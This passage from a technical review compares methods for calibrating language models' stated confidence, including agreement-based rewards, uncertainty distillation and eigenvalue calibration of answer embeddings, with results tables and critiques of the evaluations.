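| | Correctness | 30.3% | 0.135 | 0.812 | 54.5% | 0.052 | 0.736 |
| | Correctness and agreement | 27.5% | 0.078 | 0.889 | 51.4% | 0.048 | 0.781 |
| Qwen | No further training | 24.0% | 0.156 | 0.815 | 42.5% | 0.074 | 0.761 |
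| | Correctness | 26.4% | 0.156 | 0.808 | 43.0% | 0.073 | 0.755 |
| | Correctness and agreement | 24.1% | 0.116 | 0.895 | 41.2% | 0.043 | 0.810 |
| Mistral | No further training | 18.4% | 0.161 | 0.818 | 52.3% | 0.060 | 0.745 |
| | Correctness | 27.3% | 0.131 | 0.811 | 52.9% | 0.043 | 0.731 |
| | Correctness and agreement | 27.3% | 0.088 | 0.875 | 51.9% | 0.034 | 0.784 |

The last two rows for each model give the fairest comparison because they differ only in the agreement term. Adding this term improved both calibration and ranking on HotpotQA for every model. Ranking also improved on the unseen sets, by about 0.05. Calibration on those sets improved clearly for Qwen, but Llama's ECE fell only from 0.052 to 0.048, too small a change to mean much with 1,000 questions per set.

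The agreement term lowered accuracy by about 3 points for Llama on both halves of the table and by about 2 points for Qwen. It hardly affected Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA. These accuracies are averages over all eight answers, so some of the drop may come from the models giving more varied answers to hard questions. The most common answer could still be right as often as before.

Rewarding correctness alone did not worsen calibration here, and it reduced calibration error for Llama and Mistral. But these models had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't show what the same reward would do to a base model. Their accuracy on HotpotQA also rose by about 10 points, which by itself reduces overconfidence.

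Yu and colleagues also compared their method with two that reward models for stating their confidence accurately. Rewarding Doubt penalises confident wrong answers with a logarithmic loss, and RLCR adds a Brier score to the correctness reward. Their ECE, averaged over the four sets, ranged from 0.117 to 0.330, compared with 0.047 to 0.062 for the agreement reward. The comparison favours the agreement method, because it uses eight answers per question and the others use one. The researchers also counted any reply without a readable confidence as a fully confident wrong answer. Rewarding Doubt's worst result was 0.330 for Mistral, which wrote decimals instead of the required whole numbers from 0 to 10, so the researchers had to convert them.

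These errors can't be compared directly with those for semantic confidence. Yu and colleagues define confidence as $e^{-SE}$, where $SE$ is semantic entropy, and compare it with the average accuracy of the eight answers. This value never exceeds the largest class's share of the answers. For example, when the answers split five to three between two classes, it is 0.52, while the largest class's share is 0.625. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the least likely tokens, so the answers don't follow the model's original distribution.

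The choice of judge also had a large effect. Replacing GPT-4.1 nano with a rule based on shared words raised the untrained Qwen model's average ECE from 0.095 to 0.200, although the model hadn't changed. That difference is larger than any average improvement from training in the study. When the word-based rule did all the judging, the agreement reward still lowered Qwen's average ECE from 0.200 to 0.098.

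### Teaching a model to state its sampled confidence

Sampling many answers to every user question takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) does this sampling once, in advance, and trains the model to state the resulting confidence in words.

First, the model answers each of 20,000 held-out questions 100 times, and the software groups the answers by meaning and records each group's frequency. Second, isotonic regression converts these frequencies into probabilities of being right by finding the rising curve that best fits how often answers with each frequency are right. If answers that appear 90 times in 100 are right 70% of the time, the curve maps 0.9 to about 0.7. Third, the software sorts these probabilities into five equal ranges, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and labels each answer with the phrase for its range.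 An answer with a probability of 0.7 is labeled "high confidence". Finally, supervised fine-tuning on these labeled answers trains the model to state its confidence along with its answer.

This procedure adjusts the reported confidence after sampling. It does not make the sampled frequencies themselves more accurate, so the problem of semantic calibration remains.

The main tests used instruction-tuned versions of Ministral 8B and Llama 3.2 3B on two multiple-choice datasets, MMLU and SocialIQA (questions about social situations). The table compares the trained models' results with those from asking a model for its confidence and from a semantic clustering method that draws 20 answers for every test question.

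| Model and question set | AUROC: asking | Clustering 20 answers | After training | Accuracy: asking | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Ministral, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |

After training, the confidence stated with a single answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than sampling 20 answers did. Before training, Llama's stated confidence on SocialIQA did not help distinguish them, as its answers were right 68% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 65% at the highest.

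The loss in accuracy depends on the baseline. On MMLU, the trained Llama model had an accuracy of 53%, 8 points lower than the baseline that asks for a confidence, but the other baselines built on the same model had accuracies between 51% and 56%. Hager and colleagues found a clearer trade-off in a smaller model, Instruct-T5. When its training examples included up to three wrong answers per question, its AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.757, but its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 44.7%.

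They report no ECE, saying that phrases such as "high confidence" have no obvious numerical value. But each phrase stands for a known range of probabilities, so one can check whether "high confidence" answers are right 60% to 80% of the time. Their plots show accuracy rising with stated confidence, and they describe the match as close. Multiple-choice answers are also easy to group by meaning, because the software only has to compare the chosen options.

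Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA was 0.784 with the recalibration step and 0.680 without it. This difference is surprising because recalibration uses a rising curve, which can't rank a less frequent answer above a more frequent one. The five confidence levels probably explain it. If an overconfident model gives most of its answers more than 80 times in 100, then without recalibration nearly all of them count as "very high confidence" and the differences between them disappear. Recalibration spreads them over several levels.

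The correction step made almost no difference for two smaller models, Instruct-T5 and a T5 model fine-tuned on SQuAD, because both were already well calibrated. Both had been trained on supervised examples, without preferences or rewards. This result agrees with the theory that cross-entropy training produces calibration, and it comes from a different kind of model and a different research group.

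The held-out questions need to be new to the model, because a curve fitted to memorised questions makes the model's agreement look more trustworthy than it is on new ones. FLAN-T5's earlier training had included its calibration questions, and its average token probability ranked answers better than the trained confidence did (0.892 against 0.873).

### Eigenvalues in place of classes

Every method so far needs a judge to decide which answers belong together. Gruber and colleagues (UAI 2026) instead calibrate the eigenvalues of answer embeddings, which are vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together. If every embedding $\phi(s)$ has length 1, the average of the matrices $\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top$ over the sampled answers has nonnegative eigenvalues that sum to 1. These eigenvalues are the shares of the classes when answers with the same meaning have identical embeddings and all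 other pairs are perpendicular. For example, two equally common answers have eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 if their embeddings are perpendicular, 1 and 0 if they are identical, and 0.8 and 0.2 if the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Gruber and colleagues report systematic overconfidence, which for eigenvalues most naturally means that the model's answers concentrate along a few directions more than the reference answers do. An eigenvalue of 0.8 would be overconfident if the reference answers had an average squared overlap of only 0.6 with its direction. Such overconfidence concerns the spread of meanings and can't be read as a percentage of wrong answers.

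### Transfer between question types

A correction fitted to one kind of question can worsen calibration on another. The earlier model, for example, has a confidence of 0.7 on every question but answers 50% of trivia questions and 90% of arithmetic questions correctly. A correction fitted to trivia would lower its confidence to 0.5, which would double its underconfidence on arithmetic from 20 to 40 percentage points.

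The fitted temperatures suggest that this is a practical concern. For E-SC, Llama's temperature was 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions, although both datasets consist of short factual questions without a passage. Lamb and colleagues fitted a new temperature for every dataset and never tested one dataset's temperature on another. They defend fitting each dataset separately as normal practice, comparable to training a small adapter for each task, and cite earlier evidence that models need recalibration when the domain changes. Separate fitting is reasonable for a system that answers one kind of question, but a general assistant would have to recognise the kind of question before choosing a temperature.

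Hager and colleagues also fitted and tested on the same kinds of question and left unseen tasks to future work. The agreement reward has the best evidence of transfer because it improved ranking on three datasets not used in training, but all four of its datasets ask for short factual answers. Mathematics would be a harder test, particularly with a chain of thought, where base models are underconfident and a higher temperature would probably make them more underconfident.

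A simple experiment would be to fit a temperature on each of several question sets and test it on all the others. Including base models would also test the theory of pretraining. If ordinary pretraining leaves no easy gain in loss, a temperature fitted with cross-entropy to a base model's short answers should be close to 1 on every set that resembles its training text. It should be higher for post-trained versions of the same models.
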